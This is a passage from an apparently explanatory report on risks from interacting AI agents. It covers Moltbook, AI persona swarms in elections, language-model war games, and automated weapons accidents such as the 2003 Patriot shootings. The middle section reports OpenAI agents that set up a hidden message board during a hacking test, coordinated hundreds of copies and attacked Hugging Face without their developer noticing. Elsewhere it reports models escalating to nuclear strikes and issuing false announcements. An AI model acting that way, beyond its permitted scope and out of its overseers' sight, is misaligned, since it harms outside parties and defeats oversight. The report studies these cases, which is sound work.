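Their longer study period also makes the bots appear to conflict less. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed links that a new central database had made redundant, reverting 146,614 contributions by other bots to English Wikipedia in under three weeks. Its operator had prior approval, and there was no reason for other bots to reverse the removals. Tsvetkova and colleagues' data end before this clean-up, but they also believed that the conflicts they had found stopped once the database took over the links.

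About 1.5% of the reverts were part of real fights, in which the same two bots reverted each other more than twice on one article. In the two longest fights, each bot reverted the other 41 times. Wikipedia limits such fights by requiring approval for each bot's task and letting any administrator block a malfunctioning bot, but few other places where agents interact have anyone with that power.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

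Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Language-model agents post, comment and vote there, and people are only supposed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's computer and accounts. Within days, agents seemed to be founding religions and discussing their owners. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) recounts that some observers saw a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents.

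#### How many of the agents acted alone

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents on Moltbook and describes the site as free of human users. Both statements need qualifying. In early February the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change the site's database, which listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, or 88 per owner. A Wiz researcher reported that a single agent had registered half a million accounts. Moltbook also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI agent, so a person could post through a simple script.

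In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate autonomous agents from those steered by people. An OpenClaw agent left alone activates at regular intervals, while instructions from a person arrive irregularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.06.

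Li classed about 15% of active accounts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 55% as human-influenced (scores above 1), with the rest in between. Li could not trace any of the six episodes that caused the most excitement to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments.

Timing is an imperfect guide to whether an agent is acting on its own. An autonomous agent on a laptop posts irregularly if its owner closes the lid at night, and an agent that posts at regular intervals may be following a person's instruction, such as to start a religion. The figures are good evidence against treating Moltbook as a society of independent agents, but they don't measure how much of its content people invented.

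#### Which collective patterns held up

The best-supported finding is that a few posts and accounts got nearly all the attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) summarises several studies that found this pattern, which also occurs in human communities. In one study, by Wang and colleagues, the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in the human systems they compared it with. Positive feedback could produce this without any intelligence, because a post with more votes is easier to find and so gets more. Owners with thousands of accounts could also have cast many of the votes themselves.

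Moltbook had many posts but little conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* found that 93.5% of comments in the site's first days received no reply, and that about a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates.

Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that individual agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with, and that no agent stayed influential for long. Both findings could be right if agents copy a forum's general style but ignore the particular agents they interact with. Part of the response to rewards may come from owners, who can tell an agent to write more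 posts like one that did well. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of Moltbook's network, warns that the site's novelty and speed make its data hard to interpret.

### Agents that organised an attack

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, stated that recent incidents had illustrated the difficulty of controlling both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". The Bank did not name the incidents in that passage. The most likely candidate is an attack in July 2026 by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later admitted to incidents with their own systems, which the Bank may also have had in mind.

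The July attack is the best documented. OpenAI investigated it, and so did an outside team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) summarises their findings.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard test of hacking ability. One agent created a secret message board, and about 1,200 agents found it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When the first agent was running out of computing budget, it handed its work to a new agent with more resources. The new agent assigned jobs to the others, and the group developed its own management rules. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

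OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had broken into another company until Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack with a breach it had found in its own systems only after that disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that the agents' cooperation was not very surprising, since developers increasingly design agents to work together. Hugging Face runs spaces where people can add their agents to a shared message board.

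The attack differs from the 2010 flash crash, in which each program did what its owner wanted. An agent that breaks into another company's systems is already misbehaving, so this was only partly an emergent failure. Interaction made the misbehaviour worse by letting agents divide the work and pass it on before their budgets ran out. The attack also shows that agents meant to be isolated can still become connected. OpenAI had planned thousands of independent tests, but the message board connected many of them.

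In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of emergent agency among advanced AI agents. The group of agents that attacked Hugging Face is a strong candidate. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that a single agent with the same total computing budget could not have done as much.

Moltbook's agents could also talk freely, but they showed little of this organisation. An obvious difference is that OpenAI's agents all had the same hard task, so they could gain from sharing work, while Moltbook's agents mostly had no shared goal.

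### How AI personas could act on public debate

The most prominent warning about AI agents in politics is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which the journal *Science* published in January 2026. Its 22 authors include the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa and Andrea Baronchelli, who helped run the naming-game experiments. The paper describes swarms of AI agents that pose as people online, each with its own identity and memory. The agents pursue a common goal, vary their wording, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision.

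Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text many times, which made them easier to detect. A swarm of AI agents could instead pose as a nurse, a retired soldier and a student who reach the same conclusion for different reasons over several months. Readers might think the opinion is widespread, even if no single message persuades them.

The effect could grow through a feedback loop:

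1. The personas post messages and like each other's posts.
2. The platform's ranking algorithm treats the likes as a sign of interest and shows the posts to more people.
3. Some of those people like, share or answer the posts, which raises their ranking further.
4. Journalists and officials notice the apparent public mood and respond to it.
5. The personas read the responses and adjust their next messages.

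Suppose a platform shows a post to twenty more people for every like it receives, and 2% of them like it. A thousand fake likes then bring 20,000 views and 400 real likes. Each further round brings 0.4 times as many likes as the one before, a loop gain of 0.4, so the total comes to about 1,670 likes, including the fake ones. If the swarm finds a message that 4% of people like, the gain rises to 0.8 and the total to 5,000. Doubling the number of fake accounts would only double the total, so testing many messages can raise it more than adding accounts. If more than 5% of people like the post, the gain exceeds 1 and the post spreads until it runs out of new readers or the platform intervenes.

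Researchers have evidence for some of these steps separately. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the posts that about 1,250 Americans saw on X. After ten days, people who saw fewer hostile partisan posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Ranking therefore affects how people feel about the other party, at least slightly and briefly.

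An apparently coordinated online campaign can change what a state does even when investigators still disagree about who organised it. In November 2024 a little-known candidate, Călin Georgescu, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. Romanian intelligence services described a network of about 25,000 accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and the constitutional court annulled the election. The news site Snoop later reported that a mainstream party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Nobody has shown that AI agents ran the accounts.

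The last step, in which public content influences the agents in turn, already happens in simple forms. Trading programs reacted to the false tweet of 2013, and chatbots now search the web for answers. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from a Russian network of websites called Pravda and found that the chatbots repeated them a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots the same year and found false claims in only 5% of answers. They concluded that the problem arises mainly on obscure questions with few reliable sources. A swarm might therefore influence other agents most on topics that few others write about.

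### Simulated social networks

No one has observed the whole loop in a real election, but researchers can simulate parts of it. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg built a small network of 500 language-model agents for *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), giving each a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. The agents could post about the news, repost other agents' messages and follow each other. Their feeds mixed posts from accounts they followed with popular posts from strangers.

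The network developed three familiar problems. Agents mostly followed others from their own political side, a small elite attracted most of the followers and reposts, and more partisan agents got more attention. Larooij and Törnberg had not programmed these patterns, and the feed had no elaborate system to maximise engagement. They attribute the result to a loop between reposting and following. An agent reposts a provocative message, others see the repost, some of them follow the original author, and the author's next message starts with a larger audience.

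They then tried six remedies, including showing posts in chronological order, hiding follower counts and promoting posts that appeal to both sides. Most had modest effects, and some improved one problem but worsened another. Chronological feeds spread attention more evenly but made extreme views more prominent.

The simulation shows that these problems can arise without a sophisticated ranking algorithm or any malicious accounts. It is weaker evidence of how people behave, because the agents may have imitated years of online arguments in their training text, as Törnberg suspected of the agents in the naming game. A language model that plays a Republican or a Democrat may also exaggerate how partisan ordinary voters are. The network had no swarm, so the study does not measure how much damage one would do.

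### Campaigns that investigators have documented

Of the operations that companies have documented, the closest to a swarm is one that Anthropic described in April 2025. A commercial service had used Anthropic's Claude model to run more than a hundred personas on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. People still chose the clients and the political aims.

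Other documented operations used AI mainly as a writing tool. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The campaigns used its models to write comments, translate articles and invent profiles. OpenAI found no sign that this had meaningfully increased their audiences.

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor. The forum's members credited the accounts with changing their views more than a hundred times, and a draft report put the success rate at three to six times that of human commenters. The researchers decided not to publish after the forum protested. Members of such a forum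 are unusually willing to be persuaded, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted.

These cases show that AI personas can pass as people and that a language model can coordinate a hundred of them. Three stronger claims are still projections: that thousands of personas could run for months without supervision, that they could create a false consensus across a country, and that this could decide an election. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the eventual impact of swarms "is not predetermined".

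### The case that persuasion effects are small

Political campaigns have spent heavily for decades on trying to change votes, with little success. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in a 2018 paper, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on Americans' choices in general elections. They found exceptions mostly when a candidate took an unusually unpopular position or when campaigns contacted voters long before election day.

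Fake accounts have not obviously done better. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans with the Russian posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them were strong Republicans who were already persuaded. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. Posts from ordinary news media and politicians far outnumbered the Russian ones.

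Conversations with AI are more persuasive than advertisements. Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 election with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. These participants had agreed to discuss politics and paid attention throughout. People rarely give that much attention to a stranger's comment in a busy feed.

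Small effects could still matter in a close race. If a swarm reached 10% of voters and one in a hundred of them switched sides, that would be 0.1% of all voters, and the margin would move by 0.2 percentage points. That would reverse only a very close result, and only if no rival campaign offset it.

A better objection to the reassuring studies is that they measure only whether messages change individual minds. A swarm might instead change what people think others believe, or harass opponents until they leave a discussion. In the naming game, committed minorities overturned conventions without using arguments, by changing which choice succeeded. Political beliefs are much harder to change than a preference for a letter, so the comparison gives researchers something to test but no estimate of the effect.

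### Why political evidence is thinner than market evidence

There is much less evidence about interacting agents in politics than in markets, partly because political outcomes take longer to appear. Researchers could count thousands of extreme price jumps in five years of share trading, while a country may hold one national election in that time. Opinions also change over months, so the effect is never as clear at a single moment as it was during the US flash crash at 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010.

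The effect of AI agents on an election is hard to isolate because the result has many other causes, such as the economy, the candidates, a scandal or the weather. Both sides may also run campaigns whose effects partly cancel out. Researchers can compare petrol stations that adopted pricing software with those that did not, but when a swarm of AI agents reaches a whole country, they have no similar unexposed group for comparison.

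Platforms also hold most of the data. An outsider can see a post but usually can't tell who controls the account, how many people saw it or why the ranking algorithm selected it. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in 2024. Meta also bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites. Researchers have no public record of platform activity comparable to Germany's record of petrol prices.

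Because of these obstacles, it is too early to judge whether AI personas affected the results of the 2026 elections. No published study appears to have measured this for any election that year, including the American midterms in November. Eady and colleagues' study of the 2016 election appeared more than six years after the vote. Research may become somewhat faster in Europe, where rules in force since October 2025 let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to the European Union, including risks to elections.

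## War games and the record of automated military systems

Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict as each side responds to the other's last move. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears that automated forces could escalate faster than people can follow. He calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes in financial markets. The evidence on the likelihood of a flash war comes from war games, in which people or AI models play out an imaginary conflict, and from past accidents with automated weapons.

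### The flash-war argument

Scharre compared war with stock trading in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and developed the comparison in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The argument has four steps:

1. Machine speed: each side automates its weapons because the slower side loses. Even a country that distrusts its machines may have to keep up with a rival that uses them.
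2. No joint testing: each military can test its own systems, but not against the enemy's, so nobody knows how the two will interact.
3. Misread signals: a system treats a warning shot, a patrol or an error as the start of an attack and responds. A soldier can make sense of an order to defend yourself without starting a war, but a machine might not.
4. No common authority: once the exchange is out of hand, nobody has the power to stop both sides.

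Suppose each side's system answers every attack with one of equal size, but overestimates the damage to its own side by 10%. Each reply is then 1.1 times as large as the attack before it, so a round of two replies multiplies the size of the attacks by 1.21 (the loop gain). After ten rounds the attacks are nearly seven times their original size, even though both systems follow a rule of proportional response. Leaders have ten days to notice and call each other if a round takes a day, but only ten minutes if it takes a minute.

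The military race for speed closely resembles the one among high-frequency traders. Rival militaries can't inspect each other's automated weapons and don't test them together, so the weapons may first interact in a war. Trading firms can't inspect each other's programs either, but the programs interact every working day, so firms can observe the results and adjust them.

Misreading happens in markets too. In the 2010 flash crash, for example, heavy trading volume was a misleading sign of demand. But a trader can often respond sensibly without knowing why somebody is selling, whereas the right military response depends on whether the other side meant to attack.

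Unlike traders on an exchange, the two sides in a war have no common authority that can halt them both. An exchange can also cancel trades afterwards, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

Distance and limited supplies also slow wars down. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and launchers run out of ammunition. The argument therefore applies better to cyberattacks, air defence and drones fighting at close range than to a whole war.

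### Language models in charge of eight countries

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of one language model govern eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. They based the countries loosely on real ones and gave some of them the aim of changing the world order. Each day, every agent wrote its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model summarised the consequences for the next day. Each simulation started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the team ran every combination of language model and starting situation ten times.

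To measure escalation, the team sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level x a score of

2ˣ − 4.

De-escalation therefore scores −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. A country that takes one de-escalating action, one act of posturing and one non-violent escalation in a day scores 14. It would take 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear attack.

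These are the results from the neutral start. The counts are averages per run, for all eight countries together:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Companies do not offer such models as assistants, so its results mostly show how much that training matters.

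All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline in any scenario. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (given as 256% in the paper). For most models, however, the rise between the first day and the last was not statistically significant. The agents also kept building up their militaries, even though disarming would have improved their countries' political stability. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps.

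The counts of violent and nuclear actions are a better guide than the score to which model was more dangerous. The score adds up all of a country's actions, and GPT-4 took about three times as many as Llama 2. GPT-4's average score was more than twice Llama 2's, although GPT-4 took no violent actions from the neutral start and Llama 2 sometimes used nuclear weapons.

The models date from 2023, and the findings about each one are now mostly of historical interest. Even with newer models, the study's design couldn't show how different models interact, because all eight countries ran on the same model.

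### Comparison with human experts

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national-security experts, who played in teams, and with language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

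The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Lamparth's team described the simulated players as pacifists in some runs and as aggressive sociopaths in others, but their decisions did not differ significantly. A government that used such a model to predict how a cautious opponent would respond could therefore get the same prediction as for a reckless one.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

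Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in a simulation. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from thirty options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and the announcement could be false. The simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only that side was informed of the replacement.

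| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones are aimed at the enemy's homeland. Each model appeared fourteen times, counting both sides of a game against itself, so a single case is 7% of its appearances. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which had turned lesser nuclear options into the most extreme one. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out war.

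GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, GPT-5.2 would have seemed restrained to anyone who tested it only in open-ended games.

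One of these games shows how signals can be misread. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it followed through on. On turn 18 it announced a serious escalation but carried out only a conventional operation. On turn 19, the last of the game, it announced a large nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. Because of GPT-5.2's record of empty threats, Gemini had reasonably predicted that it would stop short of nuclear weapons.

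The games had very little of the negative feedback that stabilises most systems. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the thirty options were concessions, and no model chose one in any game. The most accommodating choice the models made was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times.

Some of this aggression probably came from the setup. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also produced a winner and a loser, whereas a real government can end a crisis with a compromise that both sides present as a success.

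### Results that depend on the wording

The way a decision is presented also affects how models respond. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch nuclear weapons, but all nine models played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Only one country in that game has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins immediately, so the rules give the player no reason to hold back.

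Careful instructions can also make models more restrained. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation. It concludes that governments should learn to manage the models' tendency to escalate instead of avoiding the models altogether.

A model's advice can also change with the name of the country it is advising. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, and the models often recommended milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If both sides in a crisis took advice from the same model, one might receive more aggressive advice than the other for no strategic reason.

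### A game with people and imagined machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2020, describes a war game with human players. In the game's scenario, China was the dominant power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous weapons, and the players decided how much freedom to give their machines.

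In the war game, the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring. Instead, the conflict grew until people died in the game, and the first deaths made the players much more hostile.

Players also gave their machines more freedom as a way to show their own resolve. The flash-war argument leaves out this motive, that a country may remove people from a decision to make a threat more believable. Survey experiments that Payne cites also suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

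RAND calls the work exploratory. The game shows how experts expect autonomous weapons to behave and how people might respond, but it does not test any real system, because the machines existed only in the rules and the players' imagination.

### How far to trust the games

A player who knows that nobody dies in a war game may take risks that a president would not. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the models that their actions had real consequences and never mentioning a simulation. A model might still recognise the simulation, as some of the AI traders recognised a famous experiment on price bubbles.

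Models may also imitate the text they were trained on. Novels and films about nuclear crises need some escalation to hold an audience. Rivera and colleagues suggest that academic writing has a similar bias, because it explains how wars escalate more often than how they don't. They have not tested this idea. If it is right, the games are weak evidence of any deep tendency in AI to escalate, but they remain relevant to its use, because a model that advises a real general has learned from the same material.

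Automation worried war-game researchers before language models existed. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by John Emery that found games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery attributed this to computers leaving out the moral weight that people feel when they make such decisions.

The games are good evidence that models can escalate without being told to, and that a restrained model can turn aggressive when the situation changes. The percentages are much weaker evidence because they apply to particular models under particular rules, and none of them is an estimate of how often a real crisis would turn out the same way.

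### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies a target but fires only if the crew approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the contractor took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots operate in a far more crowded part of the sky, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

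On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The computer had misclassified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly failed. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that its crew accepted the computer's classification and approved the launch. Hawley instead links the shooting to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. According to the British inquiry, quoted in *Machine Failing* (2024), the battery's crew had about a minute to decide.

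Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before they fired. On 2 April, a Patriot unit falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it homed in on the plane.

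Automated systems did interact in this case. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. This was a small emergent failure, because it could happen even when each radar worked properly. But the radars belonged to the same army and interfered with each other by accident, rather than responding to each other's moves as opponents would. The launch still required a misunderstood order.

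Much of the rest was preventable. The Army already knew from training exercises that the friend-or-foe equipment worked badly, and testers had found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for missiles. Hawley criticises the Army for naively trusting the system and preparing its crews poorly, though *Machine Failing* suggests that even experienced crews probably couldn't have done much in a minute with wrong information.

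A similar interaction may have contributed to a much deadlier accident. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. According to one reconstruction in *Machine Failing*, the ship's computer changed the airliner's tracking number to the one another American ship had entered, and gave the old number to a Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen data on a descending plane. Another explanation is that the crew mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude.

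### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, an automated Soviet early-warning system of satellites and computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide what to tell his superiors.

Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and thought it might not work properly. An attack with only five missiles also made no sense, because a country starting a nuclear war would probably launch far more. He called the operators of the ground radars, who saw nothing. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov still put the odds of a real attack at about 50–50 but reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

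No second automated system responded to the alarm, and the Americans had done nothing. The case is evidence about misread signals and the value of a person who can doubt a machine. It is weaker evidence that one man prevented a nuclear war, because Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors would still have had to decide.

Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, replied that this is truer of older programs than of language models, which can discuss why an attack with five missiles would be strange. The distinction is fair, but Petrov also had the ground radars, which worked differently from the satellites and so were unlikely to make the same mistake. A language model with only the satellite data would lack that check, however well it reasoned.

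### The Dead Hand

The Soviet Union feared that an American first strike might kill its leaders before they could order a response. In 1985 it put into service a system called Perimeter, which is better known as the Dead Hand. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leaders would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
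3. The system would check whether it could still reach the military high command.
4. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decided to act, they would launch special rockets that flew over the country and sent firing orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

The machines therefore handled detection and communication, and people made the first and last decisions. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers but rejected it. The system never carried out an attack, and it is not known to have interacted with any American system. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it still existed.

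The Dead Hand could calm a crisis as well as worsen one. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to launch at the first alarm and can wait to see whether it is false. But once leaders have switched the system on, it might register an earthquake or accident, combined with a broken communications link, as an attack.

### Drones and decision aids in recent wars

Weapons that choose their own targets have long existed. Scharre describes the Harpy, a drone that can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any enemy radar it finds without further approval. Drones are now more numerous, and software can recognise a wider range of targets.

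The war in Ukraine has produced the first well-publicised reports of autonomous drones killing people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten drones used software to choose their targets and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones in Ukraine, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The article also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to similar machines.

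These cases seem to have been exceptions. In late 2025 Scharre said that people still controlled most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, and that the drones did not really work together. Jamming gives both armies a reason to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can finish the attack alone.

Fleets of identical drones would also make correlated behaviour a military problem. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake, but a fault in one drone's software is probably in every copy.

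Far more military AI systems help people choose targets than attack on their own. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, analyses drone images and video to find possible targets. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in the Gaza war sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli military denied that the system was a list of people to kill and said that analysts checked its results independently. According to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was pushing human judgement out of military decisions, including nuclear ones.

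### Whether AI agents have escalated a conflict

No publicly documented escalation between countries or armed forces has resulted from two AI agents reacting to each other. The closest cases are the Patriot radars and possibly the *Vincennes*, but in both, the automated systems belonged to the same side and were not AI agents in the modern sense.

Opposing machines do meet in battle, for example when air-defence systems automatically track and shoot down drones and missiles. But a destroyed missile cannot respond, and people usually decide whether to launch another. A flash war would require a feedback loop in which the loss of one weapon automatically triggered the launch of the next.

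The lack of cases is only modestly reassuring. Militaries keep many incidents secret, and an outsider might not be able to tell whether a person or a program ordered a particular strike. Autonomous weapons have also rarely faced each other in large numbers, so there have been few chances for such a loop to start.

### Promises to keep people in control

Governments often answer the flash-war argument by saying that a person will always be in command. They have promised this most clearly for nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed to human control in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 agreement did not include Russia and has no means of checking whether either country complies.

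These promises cover the decision to launch but still allow AI in the warning systems that inform it. A president with ten minutes to decide depends heavily on those systems. The crew that shot down the Tornado was also in command, at least by Scharre's account, and it approved the computer's mistake.

The rules are looser for other weapons. Scharre notes that American officers often speak of keeping humans "in the loop", but that this is not official policy. Overton (2026) reports in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* that thirteen years of UN talks have produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. Before a November 2026 conference in Geneva, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose formal negotiations on such rules.

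### Whether faster information could calm a crisis

AI could also make war less likely by giving leaders better information sooner. Scharre accepts that this is a legitimate case for using it in nuclear warning. If a system needs two minutes instead of six to analyse an alarm, a leader with ten minutes in total has eight left to think instead of four. A more reliable system would also produce fewer false alarms.

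Whether leaders would use the time to think depends partly on what they fear. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a strong reason to automate its response, while one with submarines the enemy can't find can wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore predicts that countries confident in their ability to strike back will be less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. AI that made submarines easier to find would weaken that confidence, even if it never controlled a weapon.

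## Surveys, official assessments and expert disagreement

How soon interacting agents could cause serious harm depends partly on how much people already let them do. The best figures on this come from finance, where few firms yet let agents act with little supervision.

### How much British financial firms let agents do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, have surveyed the industry about AI four times. They published the latest results on 26 October in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment companies and other firms replied, and 86% of them used AI. In 2024 the figure was 75%, but different firms answered that year.

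Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The examples in this table are illustrations, and a firm can appear in several rows:

| What the agents can do | Example | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | Suggest moving spare cash to a better account | 80% |
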